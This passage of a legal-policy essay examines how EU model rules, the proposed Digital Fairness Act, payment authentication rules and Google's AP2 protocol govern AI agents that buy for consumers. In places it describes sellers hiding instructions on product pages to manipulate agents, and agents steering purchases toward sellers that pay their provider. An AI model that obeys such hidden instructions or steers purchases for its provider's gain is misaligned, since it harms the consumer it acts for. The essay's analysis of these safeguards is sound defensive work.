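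UNCITRAL judges expectations at the moment the system acts, which causes a problem when the consumer has a window to object. Suppose the agent announces at 11 p.m. that it will order 500 pods, Clara sleeps through the alert, and the order goes out at seven. A seller can argue that she should have expected the order because the agent had already told her exactly what it would do. Had she opted out of alerts, she could more easily say that the order surprised her. If courts read Article 22 in the same way, a notice she never saw could leave her worse off than no notice at all. Courts could avoid this by asking what she could expect when she gave the agent its mandate, and by counting the notice against her only if she read it.

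### Tang's and Staudenmayer's objections

At the same webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, doubted that the rules treat the agent as a mere tool, as the institute says they do, because some of their features look like agency law. Article 22, for example, releases the user when the software goes beyond what he could expect. A person holding a hammer is responsible if it slips, whatever he expected, so this rule is much closer to the limits on a human agent's authority.

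This matters for her next objection, that the rules may be unfair to sellers when an agent behaves unpredictably. Agency law protects sellers through apparent authority, and UNCITRAL's second condition gives them similar protection. If Article 22 has no equivalent, it adopts agency law's protection for buyers without its protection for sellers. The shop that packed and posted 500 pods in good faith may have had no way to tell an agent's mistake from a real order by a small office.

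Tang also thought some of the liability provisions too heavy for providers and likely to discourage innovation. Her two objections conflict, because once the agent has ordered 450 pods too many, any relief for the seller has to come from the household or the provider. The model rules contain provisions on the provider's liability to third parties, which could let the seller recover its loss. That would address her first objection, but it would add to the provider liability she criticised in her second.

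The participants also discussed insurance and whether providers are best placed to avoid the risk. There is a strong case that they are. Suppose an agent makes a €100 mistake once in 10,000 purchases. A household that buys 100 things a year would see one such mistake per century on average, so it has no reason to test the software. A provider that handles ten million purchases a year would cause 1,000 mistakes, at a cost of €100,000, and can fix the fault for everyone at once. Its liability comes to one cent per purchase. The argument is weaker for errors that the seller could catch with a short message, such as an order for 50,000 pods from a private address. The seller should send that message, and has a reason to under UNCITRAL's test.

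Dirk Staudenmayer, who heads a unit on digital transition in the European Commission's justice department, praised the rules' contribution to legal certainty but warned that some provisions may hold back innovation by imposing overly rigid obligations. The institute's summary does not record which provisions he meant, so his objection is hard to test. It still has some force, because the reporters were writing about products that hardly existed. Twigg-Flesner, in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*, describes only a "reasonable prospect" that some of these applications might become available to consumers, and he admitted when the rules came out that uncertainty about the technology had made them difficult to draft.

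In her short recorded reply, Sørensen stressed transparency, accountability and strong safeguards for consumers, which restates the purpose of the rules without addressing whether they cost too much. The institute had scaled businesses' obligations to their size, which should reduce the burden on small providers. Busch gave a fuller answer a year later. He argues that a lack of rules can also hold back innovation, because providers may stay out of the EU if they don't know whether their agents' contracts are valid, and consumers may not trust agents that nobody is responsible for. He thinks acting too late is now a greater danger than acting too early, and cites the EU's experience with online platforms, which it regulated only once doing so had become difficult and costly.

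Busch's argument supports having rules soon, but it doesn't show that these rules are flexible enough. Article 6 is fairly flexible. It requires that the consumer be able to stop a purchase but lets the provider choose the technical means, whereas the order-button rule prescribes even the words on the button. Slides from the University of Reading (2023) describe consumer law as having both a protective and an enabling function, and an objection window is a reasonable attempt to serve both. Article 6 is rigid mainly because it offers so little between asking the consumer about every purchase and announcing every purchase.

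### From model rules to contract terms

Staudenmayer's colleagues may or may not turn the articles into law, but businesses can adopt them by contract in the meantime. Sørensen was open to this at the webinar, and the institute has since started a project with UNCITRAL to write the contract terms. The project runs from December 2025 to March 2027, according to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, though the institute had earlier planned to finish in November 2026. Tang, Sørensen and Busch sit on the advisory committee. The terms will cover both consumer purchases and dealings between businesses. They will draw on the model rules and on UNCITRAL's law, which contains no ready-made clauses. Busch mentions a separate European Commission expert group that is also developing model terms for AI contracting.

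A provider could already promise Clara a confirmation step, or disclosure of its commissions, in its terms of service. Article 22 is harder to adopt this way because it takes something from the seller, who is not a party to Clara's contract with her provider. The project therefore also plans terms for platforms, which buyers and sellers would both accept when they join. Article 7 of UNCITRAL's law allows this by giving priority to an agreed procedure.

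The same freedom can work against the consumer. Article 8 applies only "unless otherwise agreed", so a marketplace could write terms that make the buyer pay for every unexpected action by the agent, and Clara would accept them in the same click as all the other terms. Her country's consumer law, which UNCITRAL left unchanged, would determine whether such a clause was enforceable.

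## Article 26 of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act

The institute's rules bind nobody until a legislature adopts them. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a law that would be binding if adopted. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling, a 2005 directive, with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The act would also add a chapter of new rules for digital markets, including Articles 26 and 27 on software that makes contracts for consumers. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, have yet to take positions and may change any part of the proposal.

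### Which software and which firms

Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take decisions and actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without needing a human to intervene. An agent that asks its user before every purchase still qualifies if it could buy without asking, according to *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article in the Czech trade publication CIOtrends. The definition is independent of the one in the EU's AI Act, so the law firm Bristows, which CIOtrends cites, thinks the new definition may cover simple tools that follow fixed rules. A washing machine that orders detergent after every thirtieth wash would probably qualify, and so would the buying agents on Kasbah in the 1990s.

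The duties in Article 26 fall mainly on the trader that makes the system available to consumers. William Fry reads this as including both a shop with its own assistant and a software company whose agent buys from many shops. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the duties apply to traders that target consumers in the EU, wherever those traders are located, and small firms are not exempt. A provider that builds its agent on another company's model stays responsible to the consumer, but Article 36 would let it recover money from a business partner whose conduct contributed to a breach. It is less clear how the duties apply when someone runs a free agent written by volunteers, because the volunteers may not count as traders.

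### The choice on first use

When Clara first uses the agent, the provider must ask her to choose one of three settings. She can confirm every contract the agent proposes, confirm only those that meet criteria she sets, or confirm none. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) gives a maximum price and time limits as examples of criteria. She can change her choice at any time. The provider must also send her a record of her choice that she can keep, such as an email, and give her understandable tools for adjusting the agent.

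When the setting requires confirmation, the agent must first show the consumer the basic facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. Asking "Shall I order your usual detergent?" would not be enough. A message with the shop's name and the price would let her notice that the detergent costs €3 more than last time, which is information the Dash Button did not provide.

The text sets no default and requires the consumer to choose actively, so a provider could not treat closing the set-up screen as choosing full delegation. It could still design the screen to steer consumers toward full delegation, with a large green button for "Let me handle it" and small grey print for "Ask me first". The Act's list of banned dark patterns would stop the crudest versions. According to CIOtrends, the list covers interfaces that present a refusal as the wrong choice or make the highlighted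 option look like the only one. Providers might well still be allowed to put the word "recommended" next to the green button.

The accounts by William Fry, Jones Day and CIOtrends mention neither a duty to renew the first choice nor a cap on what the agent may spend under full delegation. Clara can choose to set an end date, after which she would have to consent again. If she doesn't, a box she ticked on the first day could cover a €4,000 sofa five years later, provided the sofa fits her mandate. The circuit-breakers that Busch suggested for high-value purchases would have made the agent ask her before buying the sofa.

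The first day is also a poor time to decide, because Clara has not yet seen the agent buy anything and does not know how often it makes mistakes. She could start by confirming everything and relax the setting after twenty good purchases, but nothing in those accounts would oblige the provider to suggest this. Her main protection after a bad purchase is existing law. According to the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the text, using an agent does not waive consumer rights even under full autonomy, so she could usually still withdraw from the sofa contract within 14 days.

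The proposal also protects people who don't want an agent. A shop may not make access or a contract conditional on using one, and inSüdthüringen's *Verbraucherschutz* reports that businesses could not reserve products or discounts for purchases by AI agents. These rules don't cover shoppers who want an agent that asks before it buys. Suppose a provider charges €5 a month for an agent on full delegation and €8 for one that seeks confirmation. The shopper is free to choose, but must pay €3 a month more to be asked. A regulator might challenge this pricing under Article 29, which *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes as a ban on any conduct that undermines compliance with the new chapter.

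### When a seller pays the provider

Article 26(4)(b) overrides the consumer's setting, even full delegation, if someone pays the agent's provider to propose a contract or if the provider's ties to the seller create a conflict of interest. The agent must then stop and ask her, and tell her about the payment or conflict. The recitals give sponsored suggestions as an example. William Fry calls the clause a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". It goes well beyond the institute's Article 12, which requires only disclosure.

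Suppose Clara has chosen full delegation and wants a particular printer for at most €150. Her agent finds it at three shops. North charges €129 and South €135, and neither pays the provider anything. Centre charges €139 and pays the provider a 5% commission (€6.95).

An agent that looks for the lowest price buys from North without messaging Clara. Centre's commission doesn't change this, because the duty depends on which contract the agent proposes, not on which shops it looked at. An agent that favours its provider's income proposes Centre, so it must tell Clara about the commission and wait for her approval before buying.

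This is an improvement on full delegation without the clause, where she would have paid €139 and perhaps never known why. But she may not learn enough from the question. The agent must disclose the payment, the price and the seller, and none of the published accounts mentions a duty to show her North's offer. She would learn that the provider has a reason to prefer Centre, but not that buying there would cost her €10 more. To find that out, she would have to compare the shops herself, which is the work she used the agent to avoid. A better rule would also require the agent to show her the best offer from a shop that doesn't pay the provider.

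The provider also still gains from steering Clara. If she approves 70% of such proposals, the duty to ask cuts the provider's average reward for proposing Centre by 30%, to €4.87, while buying from North earns it nothing.

Suppose Centre drops its price to €119, so that the paying shop is also the cheapest. A loyal agent should propose Centre, but it has to ask Clara first, and she is on a long flight. If the offer expires before she lands, the agent may buy from North for €129 without confirmation. Clara then pays €10 more because of a clause meant to protect her. That seems acceptable given the protection in the first case, although it will annoy people who chose full delegation because they are hard to reach.

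### Would these agents ask about nearly everything?

William Fry concludes that an agent funded by subscriptions may act alone within its mandate, while one funded by commissions, affiliate fees or sponsored placements must stop whenever it proposes a conflicted contract. The more sellers pay, the more often it must stop. If Clara's agent makes 100 purchases a year, chooses without bias, and finds the best offer at a paying shop a third of the time, it asks her about 33 questions a year. If paying shops have the best offer nine times in ten, it asks her 90.

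A provider whose only income is commissions will be near the top of that range. It earns nothing on a purchase from a shop that doesn't pay commission, so it has a strong incentive to sign up as many shops as it can and to propose purchases from them. On a broad reading of the clause, its agent would therefore have to ask the consumer about nearly every purchase, even if the consumer had chosen full delegation in the settings.

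Bristows points to a possible loophole. The clause refers to payment for *proposing* a contract, and it is unclear whether this includes a commission that the seller pays only after a completed sale. If it doesn't, the first half of the clause would not cover a very common arrangement. The second half should still usually cover it, because a provider that gets €6.95 from Centre and nothing from North has a conflict of interest regardless of when it is paid.

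The narrow reading would matter most for a provider that charges every shop the same flat fee, say €1 per order. It gains nothing by preferring one shop to another, so a court could reasonably find no conflict between its interests and Clara's choice of seller. On the broad reading, the same provider would have to ask about all 100 purchases and show the same €1 notice each time. A provider that only one shop pays, but pays generously, might ask only ten times a year, although its agent has a much stronger reason to steer. The number of questions depends on how many sellers pay and has little to do with how biased the agent is. Approval fatigue makes this worse, since Clara learns to ignore the notice about €6.95 after seeing so many about €1.

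A shop's AI agent has an obvious interest in selling the shop's own goods. William Fry thinks the recitals may well cover this interest, in which case the agent could never buy from the shop's catalogue without asking the consumer. The coffee machine that orders only its manufacturer's pods would need the household's approval for every box. Telling the household that the manufacturer profits from the pods is pointless, because everyone who buys such a machine knows that, but the request would also show the current price, which the household may not know. The result is close to that of the Dash Button ruling.

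Lawmakers could treat this case more lightly with little loss. They might let a machine that sells one manufacturer's pods reorder on its own at the price the household last confirmed, and require it to ask when the price rises. A marketplace that sells its own brand alongside other firms' goods is more troubling, because shoppers may not notice that its agent prefers the house brand. The full duty to disclose and ask makes sense for such marketplaces.

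This would not necessarily drive free agents from the market. Suppose Clara's 100 purchases cost €40 each, or €4,000 in total. A 5% commission gives the provider €200 a year, and it would need to charge her a subscription of almost €17 a month to replace that. If answering each question takes €0.25 worth of her time, as in the earlier example, answering 100 takes €25 worth. Many households would rather answer the questions than pay the subscription. The free agent would then find the product and prepare the order, the consumer would approve it, and people who wanted full delegation would pay for it.

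The free version could still cost Clara more than the subscription. If steering makes her purchases 5% more expensive on average, she loses €200 a year on top of the €25. She would find this hard to notice, because each purchase would look only slightly worse than it might have been.

A provider can make the questions less of a nuisance by grouping them. One message on Friday evening could list five orders, each with its price, seller and commission, and let Clara refuse any of them. That seems compatible with the clause, but a single approval in January for every future commission from Centre would not be, because she has to confirm each contract.

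### The missing objection window

Article 26 takes a different approach from Article 6 of the institute's rules, most of all when the consumer doesn't answer.

| | Institute, Article 6 | Commission, Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the form of check-back | The provider, unless the consumer opts out | The consumer, on first use |
| Confirmation of every purchase | Yes | Yes |
| Confirmation by the consumer's own criteria | No | Yes |
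| Objection window | Yes | No |
| Purchases without any check | Presumably, if the consumer opts out | Yes, except where the provider has a conflict of interest |

Letting the consumer choose fixes the weakest point of Article 6. Under the Commission's text, a purchase that needs confirmation never goes through if the consumer doesn't respond, so a provider that earns commissions cannot profit from the consumer's silence. Conditional confirmation also lets Clara treat cat food and hotel rooms differently, an option that Article 6 does not require providers to offer.

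The Commission has dropped the middle course, though. None of the three settings tells the agent to announce a purchase and go ahead at a set time unless the consumer objects. When Clara's agent finds the €180 vacuum cleaner at 11 p.m., it therefore follows the limit she set months ago. If she wanted questions only above €200, the agent buys it. If her limit was €100, the agent waits, and she misses the €40 saving. A provider could presumably add such notices to full delegation, because nothing prevents it from telling customers more than it must, but a notice could not replace the approval required when a purchase involves a conflict of interest.

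For people who answer their messages, the loss is small. Under the first section's illustrative figures, a notice is the best option only when a wrong purchase would cost between €12.50 and about €33. Below that range the agent should buy without notice, and above it the agent should ask first. A notice is most useful when a wrong purchase would cost €25, and even then it saves only €0.05 per purchase compared with either alternative, or €5 a year for someone who makes 100 such purchases.

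The loss is much larger for people who can't answer. Clara has exempted cat food from confirmation, but the exemption doesn't apply if the pet shop pays her provider a commission. The agent then has to ask her. If she is in hospital for ten days and doesn't reply, it can't buy the food unless another shop sells it without paying a commission. An objection window would have let the order go ahead. The Commission's text could allow one for repeat orders, where the consumer knows about the commission and has already confirmed the same product from the same seller at the same price. The clause is meant to prevent purchases that she would have refused had she known who was paying the provider, and that risk is small when she has already bought the same product several times.

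### Contracts between two machines

Article 27 covers contracts where both sides act through software, for instance when a consumer's purchasing agent deals with a shop's sales agent. The seller could provide the information that EU law requires before a purchase in a machine-readable format. Some formalities would disappear, including the "order with obligation to pay" button, and the consumer would receive a human-readable confirmation of the contract afterwards.

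This settles much of the uncertainty about the coffee machine that has no button. If the machine deals with a seller's automated system, nobody in the house has to press or acknowledge anything, and only the software needs to receive the price. A household that has fully delegated the purchase may therefore first see the price after it already owes the money. The order-button rule would have prevented this, but it would also have prevented the convenience of ordering without anyone's involvement.

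The scope of Article 27 is uncertain. Many agents shop through websites built for people. The website accepts the order automatically, so both sides are automated in a sense, but the shop may not know that its customer is software. If Article 27 doesn't apply, the shop must still display a correctly labelled button, even though the agent clicks it and no human reads it.

Sellers will also try to influence the agents that read their offers, which the institute addressed in its Article 23(a). The Commission's Article 10 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, but William Fry notes that it does not address merchants who manipulate the agent, for example with instructions hidden on a product page. Whether the general rules help depends on whether a court treats the agent's decision as the consumer's own.

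Article 26 does not cover financial services. If Clara's agent books a flight and adds travel insurance, the rules on first-use choice and conflicts of interest apply to the flight but not to the policy, even if the insurer pays the agent's provider far more than the airline does. Likewise, they apply to a sofa but not to a loan the agent takes out to pay for it. The EU regulates the sale of financial products separately, which may be why the Commission left them out. Clara would still face two sets of rules in what looks to her like one purchase. Bristows adds that it is unclear how Article 26 relates to the rules on authorising payments.

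### Penalties and timing

A breach of Article 26 would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, so an authority would not have to show separately that failing to ask Clara was unfair to her. Consumers, associations and competitors could also bring claims.

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but only for infringements that harm consumers in at least two thirds of the member states, which together have two thirds of the EU's population. CIOtrends reports an exception for small and medium-sized firms. National authorities would handle other infringements. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine under national law would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million where no turnover figures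 exist.

Finding a breach may be harder than punishing it. If an agent on full delegation buys without asking from a shop that pays its provider commission, Clara sees an ordinary purchase and has no reason to complain. Without the provider's commission agreements and purchase records, nobody outside the company could tell which purchases the agent should have asked about. Article 34 would let courts and authorities order a company to disclose evidence on how an online practice works.

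The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers that short, given how many businesses would have to redesign their interfaces. But the period starts only once Parliament and the Council have agreed on a text, which may take months or years. If agreement took 18 months, Article 26 would apply from about mid-2029.

### Reactions

Most of the early reaction concerned other parts of the Act. BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups, supported the Act the day before publication. Its statement, *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, focuses on dark patterns, influencers and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, and doesn't mention purchasing agents. But in March, BEUC's checklist for lawmakers, *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), had included a request to clarify the rules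 on AI contracting.

According to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*, Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission during its public consultation that existing law already dealt with the harms in question. Whatever its merits for dark patterns, this argument is weak for agents, because providers cannot learn from the Munich judgment or *Conny* how to build a lawful agent that buys on its own.

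German press publishers sharply criticised the proposal even before its official presentation, inSüdthüringen reports, but they objected to its rules on subscriptions. techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act*, a briefing by the British technology industry's association, finds the definition of dark patterns somewhat vague and describes Article 26 without assessing it. Few companies depend on purchasing agents yet, which may explain why Article 26 has drawn so little criticism. Providers that plan to earn their income from commissions have good reason to object once they work out how often their agents would have to ask the consumer. Staudenmayer's concern about overly rigid obligations in the institute's rules would fit Article 26(4)(b) better than anything in Article 6.

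The scholar Busch calls the two articles the most innovative part of the proposal and says the duty to disclose should keep agents from becoming "double agents". He is not a neutral judge, since the Commission's impact assessment cites his work. Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 6* (2025) notes that automated contracting had come up in the Commission's earlier review of consumer law. MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) reports that Busch nevertheless warned in summer 2025 that the reform might overlook agents.

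*Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, a summary of his proposals, lists standard software interfaces through which agents could buy, cancel and withdraw, with a built-in confirmation step. The Commission's text includes the confirmation step but gives agents no general right to use a seller's website or software interface. Sibony and her co-authors welcome much of the Act but leave open whether it would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

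The Act would also provide only some of the clarity BEUC requested. Article 2 leaves the validity and effect of contracts, including purchases made by mistake, to national law. The Act would therefore specify when a provider's agent must ask the household about an order of coffee pods, but if the agent orders 500 instead of 50, the household's liability would depend on which of the 27 member states' laws applied.

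## Proof of consent in payment law and payment protocols

A law requiring an agent to ask before it buys works only if the provider complies or someone notices that it hasn't. Payment offers a firmer check because a bank or card issuer usually holds the money and can refuse to release it until the customer approves. If an agent orders 500 coffee pods instead of 50, the household can still stop the payment when its bank asks it to approve €200 instead of the usual €20.

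European banks already have to ask in this way for many online payments. Legislators introduced the requirement to prevent theft, but for an AI purchasing agent it comes close to a duty to seek confirmation.

### One approval, one amount, one payee

Payment firms in the EU and the UK must apply strong customer authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment (Freshfields, 2026). The customer proves her identity with at least two of three things: something she knows (such as a PIN), something she has (such as her phone), and something she is (such as a fingerprint).

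Online payments must also meet a condition called dynamic linking. Each approval is valid for only one amount and one payee, and the customer must see both. If Clara approves €78 for a shoe shop, nobody can use that approval to take €83 or to send the €78 to another shop.

This makes full delegation difficult. An agent that finds the right shoes at 3 a.m. can fill the basket, but it can't supply Clara's fingerprint, so she still has to approve the purchase. She can't easily do so beforehand, because the price isn't yet known and, if the agent may choose the seller, neither is the recipient of the payment. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, an article for the British consumer organisation Which?, Downes blames payment rules that require "active consent" at the point of sale for most of the delay in bringing fully autonomous agents to the UK. Choosing full delegation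 under Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would not remove the obstacle, because that setting binds the agent's provider and not the bank.

Exceptions include small payments and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. A coffee machine that always orders the same pods for €20 from the same shop could fit the exception for repeated payments. If the price rises to €21, the bank has to ask the customer again, much as a neighbour told to spend €20 would have to under section 665 of the German Civil Code. Payments that the seller initiates, such as a gym's monthly fee, are also exempt once the customer has authenticated the original agreement. A shop could let Clara's agent order under such an agreement, but she would have to sign up with that shop first.

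In March 2026, an agent chose a merchant and bought a book with a real Visa credential and no manual input from the customer, according to Callsign (2026), a company that sells fraud detection to banks. Banco Santander called it Europe's first live end-to-end agentic payment. A book costs little, so the purchase doesn't show that a bank would let an agent pay for a holiday in the same way.

The bank's approval request is also a poor check on the agent's choice, because it only has to show the amount and the payee. If the agent books a €180 hotel room for 12 June instead of 12 July, Clara sees the same message on her phone as she would for the right booking.

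### Where the EU and UK reforms stand

The EU is about to replace its payment rules. The Council adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). Parliament's economic affairs committee has since approved the text by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament plans to vote around 14 December, as The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports. Most of the regulation will start to apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably between November 2028 and January 2029.

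The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the regulation specifies more precisely when strong customer authentication applies and how to treat payments that a seller initiates. That could help providers build agents around standing agreements with particular shops. But Legal 500 and The Paypers list measures on matters such as fraud, open banking and access to cash, none of them specific to AI agents. Negotiators reached a deal on the regulation in November 2025, but it was proposed in 2023, when hardly anyone could buy anything through an agent.

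British policymakers are asking specifically about AI agents but have not yet changed the rules. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates payment firms, said it would consider whether agentic payments need new regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026). In July, HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) asked how the law should adapt to agents, and listed consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments as areas that might change. Replies are due by 6 October, according to Linklaters.

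The British government has also committed to removing strong customer authentication from legislation so that the FCA can write outcome-based rules. An earlier review found that the current technical standards reduced fraud but made paying more burdensome. An outcome-based rule might require a bank to make sure that the customer agreed but not prescribe a fingerprint for each payment, so a spending limit she signed in advance might be enough. Banks would have to decide for themselves what is enough, which may make them cautious. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, expects agents to need new rules on liability as well as consent.

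### Signing with the buyer present

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical way to prove consent, in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported it at launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins, is taking over work on the specification.

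In AP2, a mandate is a digitally signed record of what the agent may do. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out how a purchase works in version 0.2 when the buyer is there to approve it:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs it, which fixes the product and the price.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate identifies the basket and goes to the shop. The payment mandate states the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the money.
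3. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app, shows the details to Clara. She approves with her fingerprint, and the app signs both mandates with her key.
4. Her digital wallet checks the payment mandate and releases a token, a stand-in for her card number that works only for this purchase.
5. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the basket it signed. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same basket and takes the payment.
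6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the signed basket. If anyone changes the price afterwards, even by a cent, the codes no longer match and the order fails.

The trusted surface must run on fixed code, without a language model. Otherwise a shop could hide commands in its product page that make the agent show Clara one basket while she signs for another. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and uses fixed code for all the checking.

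This procedure fits easily with dynamic linking, because Clara approves an exact amount for a named payee. It adds fairly little to what shoppers already have. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a traditional online checkout can often replace it when the buyer is present.

### "Buy these shoes if they fall below €80 before Friday"

The protocol is more useful when the buyer is absent at the time of purchase. On Monday evening, Clara finds a pair of blue running shoes for €95 and tells her agent to buy them if the price falls to an amount she sets. The agent cannot ask her to sign for a basket, because no basket at that price exists yet. Instead, it asks her to sign "open" mandates, which contain conditions for a later purchase. When the price falls, the agent uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for the actual basket.

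| When | What the record contains | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 p.m. | Open mandates: one pair, this product code in size 39, from this shop, at most €79.99 from her card, by the end of Thursday, for use by this agent only | Clara, on the trusted surface | Clara, who compares the conditions with what she asked for |
| Wednesday, 2 p.m. | The basket: the shoes for €78, delivery included | The shop | The agent |
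| Wednesday, 2 p.m. | Closed mandates for that basket | The agent | The wallet checks the signatures, amount, payee, card and date. The shop checks the product, the quantity and its own place on the list. The processor checks that the payment matches the basket |

If every check succeeds, the shop sends the shoes and Clara first learns of the purchase from the receipt. The agent may not use the same mandates for a second basket unless it has a signed rejection of the first, so she should not end up with two pairs.

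If any condition fails, the agent can't complete the purchase without Clara. If the shoes drop to €78 but delivery costs €4.95, the wallet must refuse the payment, because the limit applies to the total, which is €82.95. Clara may well have meant the limit to cover only the shoes, and she would need to notice the difference on Monday, when the trusted surface shows her the limit. If a different shop offers the same pair for €65, the agent can't buy there, because she approved only one seller.

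In these cases AP2 stops the payment but doesn't require the agent to tell Clara why. A good agent would message her on Thursday to say that the total is €2.96 over her limit and ask whether to go ahead, rather than let the mandate expire without telling her.

Other companies can also send a purchase back to Clara. If her mandate doesn't mention a size, the shop can return an "unresolved constraint" error, and the agent can then ask her to approve a specific basket. Her card issuer can demand an extra security check, which she has to complete herself on a trusted screen. If an issuer did this for every purchase, its customers would have to confirm each AP2 purchase individually.

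European issuers may have to do that, because it is uncertain whether Monday's fingerprint counts as strong customer authentication for Wednesday's payment. Clara approved one payee, but she approved a maximum of €79.99 rather than the €78 she paid. EU rules already accept something similar when a customer lets a car hire firm block a sum on her card before the final bill is known, since her approval covers the blocked sum. A mandate with one shop and one maximum is fairly close to this, but a mandate that lets the agent choose among thirty shops is not, even though an agent would be most useful for that kind of shopping.

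### Conditions that software can't check

These shoes are an easy case because a product code identifies them. The first version of AP2 let the buyer sign a description in ordinary language, such as a request for two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible for up to $1,000 in total. Version 0.2 uses conditions that software can verify, such as product codes, shops, amounts and dates. Developers can define new kinds of condition, but anyone who receives a condition they don't recognise must treat it as unmet.

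This makes the signed record more reliable but less expressive. For example, "comfortable running shoes under €80" has no product code. The agent could search the market and put forty acceptable codes in the mandate, but Clara would probably sign the list without reading it. Or it could leave the product out of the signed conditions, but then the shop could check only the budget.

When a request is vague, the seller can help decide whether to ask the buyer for a choice. In the concert example from the first version of AP2, the seller finds three kinds of seat that meet the buyer's description. The seller may send the buyer these options or sell the cheapest tickets that qualify. AP2's designers expect sellers to weigh the risk of losing the sale by asking against the risk of returns and unhappy customers if they don't ask.

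That may produce too few questions. Suppose the seller earns €20 on the tickets and 30% of buyers miss the message and lose their chance to buy. Asking then costs the seller €6 on average. A shoe shop that pays for returns might still ask, to avoid sending out the wrong pair. A ticket seller that refuses refunds saves nothing by asking, even though its buyers would benefit more from the question because they can't get their money back for a bad seat.

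### The card networks and the Legal Context Protocol

All four global card schemes have launched frameworks for agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. These frameworks start from the problem of telling a customer's agent from a fraudster's program. Shops have spent years blocking bots, and they will probably block both if they can't tell them apart.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* compares the main schemes. Visa gives agents credentials that banks can verify while they authorise a payment. Mastercard issues tokens that link a particular agent to a consumer's account and to what the consumer has authorised. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, lets a site recognise visits from known agent platforms. AP2 relies on other systems to identify trustworthy agents. A verified agent can still buy the wrong shoes, so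 a shop could reasonably use one of these schemes to decide whether to deal with Clara's agent and AP2 to check what she allowed it to buy.

The Legal Context Protocol deals with the choices an agent makes within its budget. PYMNTS gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent can choose the airline, accept a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip across several charges without asking again. The protocol records the terms the merchant offered and the terms the agent accepted, and it halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

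This is conditional confirmation, and both triggers fit the earlier rule for when asking is worthwhile. But with a threshold of $1,000 per charge, an agent could book the whole holiday in four charges of $700 without checking back. AP2's budget condition would avoid this problem because it adds up successive payments. Price is also only a rough measure of risk. Since the Legal Context Protocol already records the merchant's terms, its users could sensibly make "non-refundable" a trigger as well.

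### What a signature proves

Clara's signature on a mandate is good evidence that someone with access to her key approved its conditions and that nobody has altered them since. AP2 also allows a weaker arrangement, in which the agent's provider signs after she has approved the conditions in its app. Shops and banks then have to trust the provider's claim that she approved them.

The signature does not show in either case that the purchase suited Clara. Suppose she lets the agent choose any of forty running shoes for up to €150, and hidden text on a shop's page causes it to pay €149 for a pair that other shops sell for €60. The product is on the list, the price is within the limit, and every signature is valid. AP2's documentation describes the conditions only as a limit on the damage when an agent chooses badly. For the blue shoes at €79.99, that limit is tight because Clara chose the product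 and the price herself. In the running-shoe example it is €150, and a mandate with a €3,000 budget and no other conditions would limit the damage very little.

A signature can even weaken the buyer's position. Under the non-binding dispute guide in the first version of AP2, if the agent picks blue shoes instead of red ones and the buyer approves the basket, her signature shows that she accepted the blue pair. Suppose 100 buyers receive a basket with such a mistake and, because of approval fatigue, only five notice. The other 95 get the wrong shoes, and their signatures can be used as evidence against them.

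The guide also covers an agent that breaks the buyer's conditions without her approval, since comparing the two records would reveal the difference. It has no entry for an agent that meets every condition but still chooses poorly.

### Who pays when the agent buys badly

In September 2026 NatWest, Bank of America and other lenders warned that shopping agents were developing faster than industry standards and consumer protection. According to ConsumerAffairs, which cites Reuters, the banks worry about agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, and about agents that steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They also fear that customers won't know whom to contact when a purchase goes wrong. The banks want clearer disclosure when AI takes part in a transaction and more transparency about how agents decide.

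The banks have a commercial interest here because, as Freshfields points out, agents could weaken their direct relationship with customers. Their concerns are still reasonable, and signed mandates address some of them. With AP2, the agent can pay with a token and never see the card number, and Clara can restrict the agent to her credit card. But the protocol doesn't specify whom she should call, and its designers leave each payment network to set its own liability rules.

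Those rules depend heavily on whether the customer authorised the payment.

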